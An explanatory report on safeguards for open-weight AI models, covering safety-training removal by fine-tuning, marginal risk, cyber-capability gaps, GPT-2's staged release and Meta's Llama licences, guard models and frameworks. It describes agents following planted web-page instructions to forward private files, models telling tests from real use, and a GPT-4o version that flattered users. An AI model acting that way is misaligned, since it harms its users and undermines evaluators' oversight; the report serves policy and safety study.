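# Layered safeguards and voluntary safety standards for open-weight AI models

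## What publishing model weights changes for safety

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers learned in training. They encode the model's knowledge and abilities, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. The usual alternative is a hosted model, whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers while users send prompts and receive answers through a website or a programming interface (API).

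There are more levels of access than these two. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists seven, ranging from models that nobody outside the company can access to releases of weights, training data and code with no limits on use. Much of what people call "open source AI" falls short of that last level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. For safety, though, releasing the weights matters most, because it gives control of the model to anyone who holds a copy.

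### Where the safeguards sit

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns from a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on new data to add skills or change its behavior. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so its effects are included when the weights are published. But the weights also contain the underlying knowledge, so a model that declines to explain an attack may still be able to explain it.

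A guard model is a separate model that screens the prompts sent to the main model and the answers it produces. A hosted provider runs the guard model on servers that users cannot access. The provider can also watch for misuse, ban accounts and patch the main model.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it to remove the refusals that fine-tuning put in, and anyone running it can leave out the guard model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider external filters well worth releasing alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. They also point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's safety training.

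A developer also cannot recall weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not replace the copies people have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has over 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A download site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working.

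### Which layers survive

Developers of hosted models rely on defence in depth, layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Publishing a model's weights affects each layer differently.

| Layer | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out dangerous material limits what the model knows | Survives, though a determined user can try to teach the model what is missing |
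| Safety training | The model declines harmful requests | Ships with the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning |
| Testing before release | Informs the launch, and the provider can retest and patch | The findings cover modified copies only if the testers modified the model too |
| Release channel | The provider can narrow access again at any time | Staging and gating work until the first uncontrolled copy |
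| Guard model | Runs out of users' reach | Whoever runs the model can switch it off |
| Licence | The provider can close an offender's account | Legal force only |
| Monitoring afterwards | The provider can see how people use the model | The developer sees nothing by default |

Filtering training data is the most durable layer of safeguards because it keeps dangerous material out of the model from the start, leaving no separate safeguard for users to switch off. Casper and colleagues find the evidence so far favourable for filtering out whole domains of science, but much less so for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering out hacking knowledge is awkward because defenders use it too.

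Safety training is not durable, so researchers have tried to build versions that resist tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal workings after release that defeat its safeguards. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tampering still defeats these versions within minutes. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the time and resources this takes.

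Testing does not block misuse by itself, but it helps the developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, a step that cannot be undone. Ordinary tests measure the model as released, while a malicious user may run a very different version. Developers can account for this with worst-case testing, in which they first remove the safeguards and train the model to perform as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues write that tests of any kind of model can still miss a dangerous ability, because it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

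The remaining layers depend on someone being able to enforce them. A developer can widen access step by step (staged release) or give the weights only to people who apply or accept terms (a gated download), and either approach gives it time to notice problems. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to verify once the weights are out, and that malicious actors can ignore restrictions on what they may use it for. Licences are probably most effective at restraining companies that have something to lose in court.

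How closely a developer can monitor an open-weight model depends on where people run it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between users' own machines, general cloud services, and platforms dedicated to hosting models. Operators of the dedicated platforms know which model is running, and a developer can arrange some oversight with them. Elsewhere, watermarks and similar tracing methods can at best help identify a model after the fact.

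AISI's overview sorts eleven techniques by how they attach to the model. Three belong to the model itself: curated training data, tamper-resistant fine-tuning, and methods for tracing a model's ancestry. Two are scaffolding around it, namely markers that identify AI-generated content and tools that monitor or filter what goes in and out. AISI regards the scaffolding as trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a ready-made part for companies building products. The other six are procedures:

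- audits with full access to the model
- documentation
- staged deployment
- checks on who the users are
- withdrawing a bad model and replacing it with a safer one
- not publishing the weights of a high-risk model at all

AISI rates curated training data and full-access audits among the most important safeguards. Both are applied before release. The ratings are the best guesses of AISI's safeguards researchers, who also say that no current technique offers a hard guarantee.

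### What stacking is worth: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hosted model has three layers: a guard model that screens prompts, the model's own refusal training, and a second guard model that screens answers. Each stops 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, independently of the others. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 pass the first layer, 10 pass the second and 1 passes the third:

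0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. A user who runs the model at home can leave both guard models off, and refusal training alone lets through 100 of the 1,000 requests. If the user also removes the refusal training, or downloads a derivative (a modified copy) from which somebody else has removed it, all 1,000 get through. Data filtering stops no requests, so it isn't part of this multiplication, but it can make the answers less useful to the person asking.

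Even the 1 in 1,000 figure overstates the hosted model's safety. The multiplication assumes that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In practice, a well-disguised request may get past both the guard model and the main model, particularly if the developer trained both on similar examples. If the second and third layers each catch only half of what reaches them, because earlier layers have already caught the easy cases, 25 requests in 1,000 get through instead of 1.

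Attackers can also try again. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000 per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 1% of the time. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts succeed around half the time. The gap is large, although the comparison is loose because the report's figure comes from tests of actual safeguards, not from a three-layer model like this one.

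With published weights the layers have a further weakness in common, and probably a worse one: the same person controls all of them.

### What openness gives in return

Kapoor and 24 co-authors, including people from universities, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describe the benefits of open weights and their limits. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open-weight model more deeply than one they reach only through an API, though access does not ensure that anyone will. Several kinds of safety research need the weights themselves, including interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. But weights alone do not show what was in the training data, which some research needs, such as tracing where a model's biases come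 from.

Local control matters most to people with sensitive data or unusual needs. A hospital can run a model on its own hardware without sending patient records to another company, and no provider can alter or withdraw the model it depends on. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

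Publishing weights also shifts power away from the developer. The developer of a hosted model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. Open weights let others set different limits, which is both a benefit and the source of the safety problem. They also lower the cost of entry for companies that could never afford to train a large model, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much to reduce concentration among the makers of chips and computing hardware.

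Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that if the United States stopped releasing its own, the world would have to rely on developers whose safeguards the US government cannot influence. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open-weight models instead. This requires guardrails that users cannot easily remove, which researchers have not yet developed.

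### Marginal risk

Since both the benefits and the dangers are real, much of the debate turns on how much danger a particular release adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk: the risk from a release beyond what existing models and other technologies, such as web search, already make possible. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
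2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open-weight image models had made these far easier for non-experts to produce and plausible defences seemed difficult. Their judgement about software depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance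 between attack and defence. Nearly three years of progress have made that assumption less certain.

The added risk of publishing a model's weights also depends on what is already available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this risk as minimal where a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Accessibility matters because, if the only other model with a given ability is hosted behind monitoring and account checks, an open-weight model that only equals it still lets people use that ability without those controls. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm may follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further.

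Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. This can happen if every developer compares its model with the best one already available for download, because each step then looks small and each release raises the baseline for the next.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between the best open-weight and the best hosted models therefore matters, and AISI has measured it for hacking. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus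 4.6, a hosted model released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. One range involved a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

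A newer test, from 8 December 2026, suggests that the gap between open-weight and hosted models has roughly held while the capabilities of both have risen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with a hosted Anthropic model from June. Martin (2026) gives the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, too small a difference to be meaningful. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos not at all. Neither completed the hardest range, though two newer hosted models from OpenAI have. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

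Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks even without modification, so refusal training was not preventing any of them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing the weights. AISI's scores show that the model still had a good deal of hacking ability, but they cannot show how much the reduction removed without a version trained on the unreduced data for comparison.

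The estimated gap between open-weight and hosted models depends on the measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which scored 160, just below the 162 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best hosted models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

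The lag tends to be shorter on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between 3 December and the date a publicly available hosted model first matched each open-weight model's score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. A model with a short general lag can still be far behind in a particular skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released, but it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these comparisons exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

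AISI values the gap between hosted and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will likely match today's best hosted models in 2027.

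## GPT-2, 2019: release in stages

OpenAI tried to give defenders this kind of time in 2019, when it published the language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could often continue coherently for a page or more, though it was weak by later standards. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, reported reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

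AI researchers at the time usually shared the models they trained. OpenAI instead withheld the full GPT-2 model and published a version about 8% of its size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions and use the time between them to study the effects.

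| Date in 2019 | Size published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector, and access to the larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the process so far and a model-sharing contract for other labs to reuse |
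| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The November date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Older accounts list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, OpenAI's first labels for them.

### The work between stages

Four outside institutions studied both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the models' text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what extremists could do with the models, and the University of Oregon examined the models' biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the models' output after fine-tuning.

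The early results gave reason for concern. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in Cornell's research had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation operation probably would. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for each.

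Detection was also hard. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its November detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

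OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is fairly weak evidence, because people running their own copies send nothing back to the developer. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### Why OpenAI published the full model

The Cornell team had also asked people to score the credibility of text from three of the four model sizes. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

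This is marginal-risk reasoning, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline, and it has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues see in any series of releases. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million model to the full one, but 0.65 of that rise came with the model OpenAI had already released in August, so the last step looked small, at 0.19. The score also doesn't measure how much work it takes to get a convincing text, a factor OpenAI had said it considered in May.

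A second reason to release the full model was that it would help researchers building defences, since detectors became more accurate and robust when OpenAI trained them on the output of larger models. OpenAI also published its own detector, while conceding that this would help people evade it.

By November, other developers had published larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last three months of the release therefore demonstrated the procedure more than they protected anyone from GPT-2.

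### The objections

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Lipton (2019), on the blog *Approximately Correct*, called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of strong labs might produce within a month or two. He did not dismiss the risk, having trained a network to fake product reviews in 2015. But he argued that withholding one model achieved nothing when the whole field was heading the same way, and that a publicity campaign was a poor way to start a serious discussion. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

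Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the lab was worried about impersonation and fake news. In its announcement, OpenAI had already acknowledged that others could rebuild the model, but argued that withholding it would limit who did so first and give the field more time for discussion. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that developers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish.

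The critics seem to have been closer to the truth about GPT-2 itself. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back on the episode as a time when "wild-eyed technologists" made very confident claims. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark says that forecast harms do tend to arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

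The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized how OpenAI withheld the full model but took no position on whether withholding it was right. A few journalists had tried the model before the announcement, while academics could not. OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment of them, and outsiders could not check it. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, it means that a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. OpenAI had no other maker to alert and no fix to wait for, and in February it had set no date for releasing the full model.

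OpenAI's later steps addressed part of this criticism. The May plan set out a path towards full release, and the partnerships gave some academics access. But OpenAI chose the partners, and EFF had asked for academic researchers in general to have access.

### Others rebuild it

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training a copy would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected at least a couple of months' breathing room, and welcomed it. But such a delay stops small organisations, not a government planning a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered the most likely serious misuser. It also keeps the model from people who might use it to build defences. Howard did not know whether releasing or withholding the model was better.

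Connor Leahy, a student, was among those who tried to rebuild the model. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and at first believed he had matched GPT-2, but he reported in *Addendum* (2019) that he had not. On one standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better, his copy scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. He had planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to others, including OpenAI.

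The first public copy of the full-size model came in August, soon after OpenAI's third stage. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling built it with about $50,000 worth of computing, as Howard had estimated. The copy's scores were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that secrecy protected nobody because so many people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

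The students had adapted their code from Grover, a similar model that was also being released in stages, so Grover's release helped to undo GPT-2's. Grover's developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, were holding back its largest versions.

Still, six months passed before a public copy appeared, longer than Lipton or Howard had suggested it might take. The difficulty of replicating GPT-2 does not fully explain the delay, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, none of which had published a full-size copy. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because other people cooperated, and two students were able to end it by publishing a copy.

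### What a stage can do

Staged release is useful if someone can learn or build something before the next stage. Defenders can study a weaker model, and the developer can see how people use it and change its plans. OpenAI said in August that it might still withhold the full model because of a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model. It could not have withdrawn the models it had already published, so at each stage it could only decide whether to release the next one.

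The protection ends when the planned delay runs out, a rival publishes something equivalent, or the model leaks, whichever happens first. GPT-2's protection ended about six months into the nine-month staged release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Even a delay that runs its full length can achieve little if the people who need to prepare have no access or no reason to act. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes independent audits during staged releases. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing theirs. OpenAI's partners had no such protection, but they still reported unwelcome findings.

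Evidence from an early stage may also not apply to later ones. GPT-2's stages were separate models of different sizes, and OpenAI found that text from the larger ones was harder to detect. Three months without apparent problems from a small model is therefore only limited evidence about a larger one.

### The gradient of release

Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later joined Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between publishing and withholding a model with a six-level scale, based on models announced between 2018 and 2022.

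| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the provider's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
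| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The third and fourth levels both cover hosted models. Each step towards openness reduces some control over misuse but allows more outside scrutiny and makes power less concentrated. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can make for a website, an API or a download, but considers it unreliable for downloads.

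Staged release is an awkward category on the scale because it describes movement along the scale. Solaiman sorted models by their original release, so GPT-2 appears under "staged" even though it had long been downloadable by 2023.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds a distinction that the scale leaves out, between whether a model is available and whether people can use it in practice, which depends on computing resources, ease of use and how well the model suits the task. Running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally required processors costing at least $200,000 at the time, so many researchers could not run it even though the download was free. A simple chat page, meanwhile, can let malicious people with few technical skills use a model. GPT-2 became easier to use in a similar way in 2019, when Adam King, a developer outside OpenAI, built a website where anyone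 could type prompts to the published versions.

### Did others copy it?

In 2019, several other developers chose to stay within the size limit OpenAI had set for its public release of GPT-2. Hugging Face decided not to publish its own large GPT-2 model, and Grover's developers explicitly adopted a similar approach. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the publicly released sizes of Grover and GPT-2.

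Solaiman's timeline shows restricted access becoming more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful models, while models under six billion parameters generally stayed open. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. EleutherAI and BigScience, groups founded on openness, published everything. The trend fits EFF's earlier warning that big labs would come to see withholding models as acceptable, although commercial motives could have produced the trend without GPT-2.

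The term is also used more loosely now. *Staged release*, an analysis on an AI safety forum, observes that for hosted models it means little more than limiting the initial release, for instance to fewer users or by leaving out fine-tuning. Its author doubts that this adds much when each model is only slightly better than the last, or when a developer already tests and monitors well, but expects it to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Staged releases that end in published weights returned in 2026, in one case moving from API access to hosted fine-tuning to weights, and in another as a two-week delay before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

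## Meta's Llama models: gated downloads, licences and bundled filters

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced a language model called LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and tried to control who could get it. With GPT-2, OpenAI had instead controlled when the public got each model. Meta offered all four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, at the same time, but people had to apply for the weights through a form, and Meta decided case by case. It intended access for researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, who had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use.

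The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link led to a network where users share files directly with one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it defended the approval process. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around it and said its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

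In June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and had done little to prevent abuse. They asked how the company had assessed the risks before the release and what it had done since the leak. They also wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This difference is unsurprising because LLaMA was a pretrained model without refusal training. The application form was therefore almost its only safeguard.

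### What a gate can do

A gate still has some value. A developer that approves each recipient knows who holds the weights and can warn them if it finds a serious flaw. It can also sue anyone who breaks the terms or refuse them later models. Having to apply and wait puts off the casually curious. These effects are strongest on institutions, which have budgets and reputations to protect.

Secrecy is much harder to maintain, because it depends on the least careful recipient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, with 100 recipients, and about 63% with 1,000. Gated access protects secrecy best when very few people are approved, but Meta wanted many researchers to study LLaMA.

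After a leak, the application process mainly slows down people who follow the rules. An academic still has to apply and wait, while someone planning a fraud can download a leaked copy without giving a name. The developer's list of recipients no longer shows everyone who has the model.

It is hard to establish how much harm followed from the LLaMA leak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

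### Llama 2: a licence instead of a gate

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including businesses. Users still had to give their details and accept terms, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta had largely stopped choosing its users and instead tried to restrict how they used the model through those terms.

Some of those conditions protected Meta's business but did little for safety. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. Meta also banned using the model's output to improve a competing language model, a rule it relaxed in 2024.

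The safety conditions are in an acceptable-use policy that forms part of the licence. The policy prohibits using the model for terrorism, weapons development, military purposes, child exploitation, fraud or disinformation, among other things. Developers who build products with the model must tell their own users about known dangers. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy, and they must then delete the model.

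Like other licences, Llama's terms mainly restrain companies that have something to lose in court. They also protect Meta, which can show that it prohibited a harmful use. Meta is least able to enforce them against people who got the model from somebody else and never gave Meta their details.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's terms banned military use. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. Within days it announced an exception to the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors. The ban therefore depended partly on whether Meta trusted the user, and not only on how dangerous the use was.

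### The guide and the guard models

With Llama 2, Meta also published a voluntary responsible-use guide for people building products. Meta advises them to define what the product is for, fine-tune the model for that purpose, filter its inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. The guide helps small companies that have no safety team.

Meta released a chat version of Llama 2 with refusal training, alongside a raw version without any. In December 2023 it added Llama Guard, a guard model made by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2. Llama Guard labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and classifies the type of harm. The operator decides what to do with the label and can change the list of harms, so a school might screen out far more than a company whose business is moderating violent content.

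LlamaFirewall, which Meta's researchers published in 2025, is used mainly with agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. An agent may read a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, for example to forward private files, and may follow them as if they came from its user. According to One Giant Leap's *Could open models be safe enough to trust?*, one part of LlamaFirewall detects attempts to override the model's instructions, another audits the agent's reasoning as it works, and the third checks the code it writes.

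On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, the first two parts together cut the attackers' success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. They also cut the agent's score for completing tasks by about a tenth, from 0.477 to 0.427. These results come from a fixed benchmark, and real attackers can adapt to the defence by studying LlamaFirewall's open-source code.

LlamaFirewall protects an agent's operator from outsiders. Llama Guard can also protect an operator's customers and stop them from misusing the service. These operators have a reason to leave the protection on, but someone who downloads Llama to misuse it is the operator and has no such reason.

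### A written limit

On 3 February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which it had promised at the AI summit in Seoul the year before. The framework addressed a question that these measures had left open, whether Meta would ever consider a model too dangerous to release. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous, given how hard the company had campaigned for openness, but criticised the document's omissions and ambiguities. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* noted that Meta still argued for openness alongside the framework, stating that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential".

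On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced the document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both versions start with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and then identify scenarios in which an AI model could help cause them. Meta then assigns each model one of three risk levels, based on how much it could contribute without safeguards.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it (2026) | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
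|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to such a scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Release | Deploy |

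The 2026 version is stricter about which models count as dangerous. The main standard in 2025 was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning it was the essential controlling factor. Now the model need only be a material factor. However, the responses are more permissive, because Meta may proceed at any level if it puts safeguards in place and confirms that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

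The change is smaller than the table suggests, because the 2025 version also left room for safeguards. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, read it as requiring Meta to reduce a serious risk before any outside release, and to stop development only if it could not reduce the very worst risks. The post inferred that, in practice, Meta would not publish the weights of a dangerous model but might still offer it through an API. Version 2 drops the "Do not release" response that supported that reading, so Meta would now withhold a model only if it judged the safeguards insufficient.

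The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk make that judgement. Wang has led the rebuilding of Meta's AI efforts, so one of the two people who can approve a release has a strong interest in doing so. Meta's board and an internal compliance team provide some oversight, but the framework gives no outsider a veto.

### What the framework requires for open weights

Meta wrote in April 2026 that the same standards apply to its frontier models whether it releases them openly, through an API or in its own products, so open-weight models have no separate risk limit. Their testing is different, and on paper it covers the worst case. Before publishing weights, Meta says it will train the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do in someone else's hands. It also says it will judge its safeguards against adversaries who can fine-tune the model.

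To rate hacking risk, for example, Meta starts with simple challenges that each involve a single target. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats the model as high risk until it has run harder tests. Completing an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off any alarms is one result that would confirm the high rating. The networks in the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro had no defenders, so success there would not by itself meet this criterion.

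Meta relies mostly on refusals to guard against chemical and biological risks. For example, it would expect a model above the moderate level to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% when the requests come with standard attacks on its safety training. A model could therefore pass this part of the assessment while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that come with these attacks. Meta says it may set higher thresholds where the form of release makes the risk greater.

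These two sets of rules are difficult to reconcile for an open-weight model. If fine-tuning can remove refusals, and Meta must assume that adversaries can fine-tune, refusals should count for little when it decides whether to publish the weights of a high-risk model. Version 2, if followed strictly, would then rule out nearly all such releases, much as "Do not release" did. Meta does not draw this conclusion in the document, so outsiders can check it only against what the company publishes.

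### What Meta published and what it kept

In April 2025, two months after the original framework, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against the framework, as Özcan and colleagues pointed out. This did not break a promise, because the 2025 version contained no commitment to publish such results. In version 2, Meta commits to publishing a report on each frontier model in connection with its release, and to updating the report if it later opens the weights of a hosted model.

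In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but did not release its weights.

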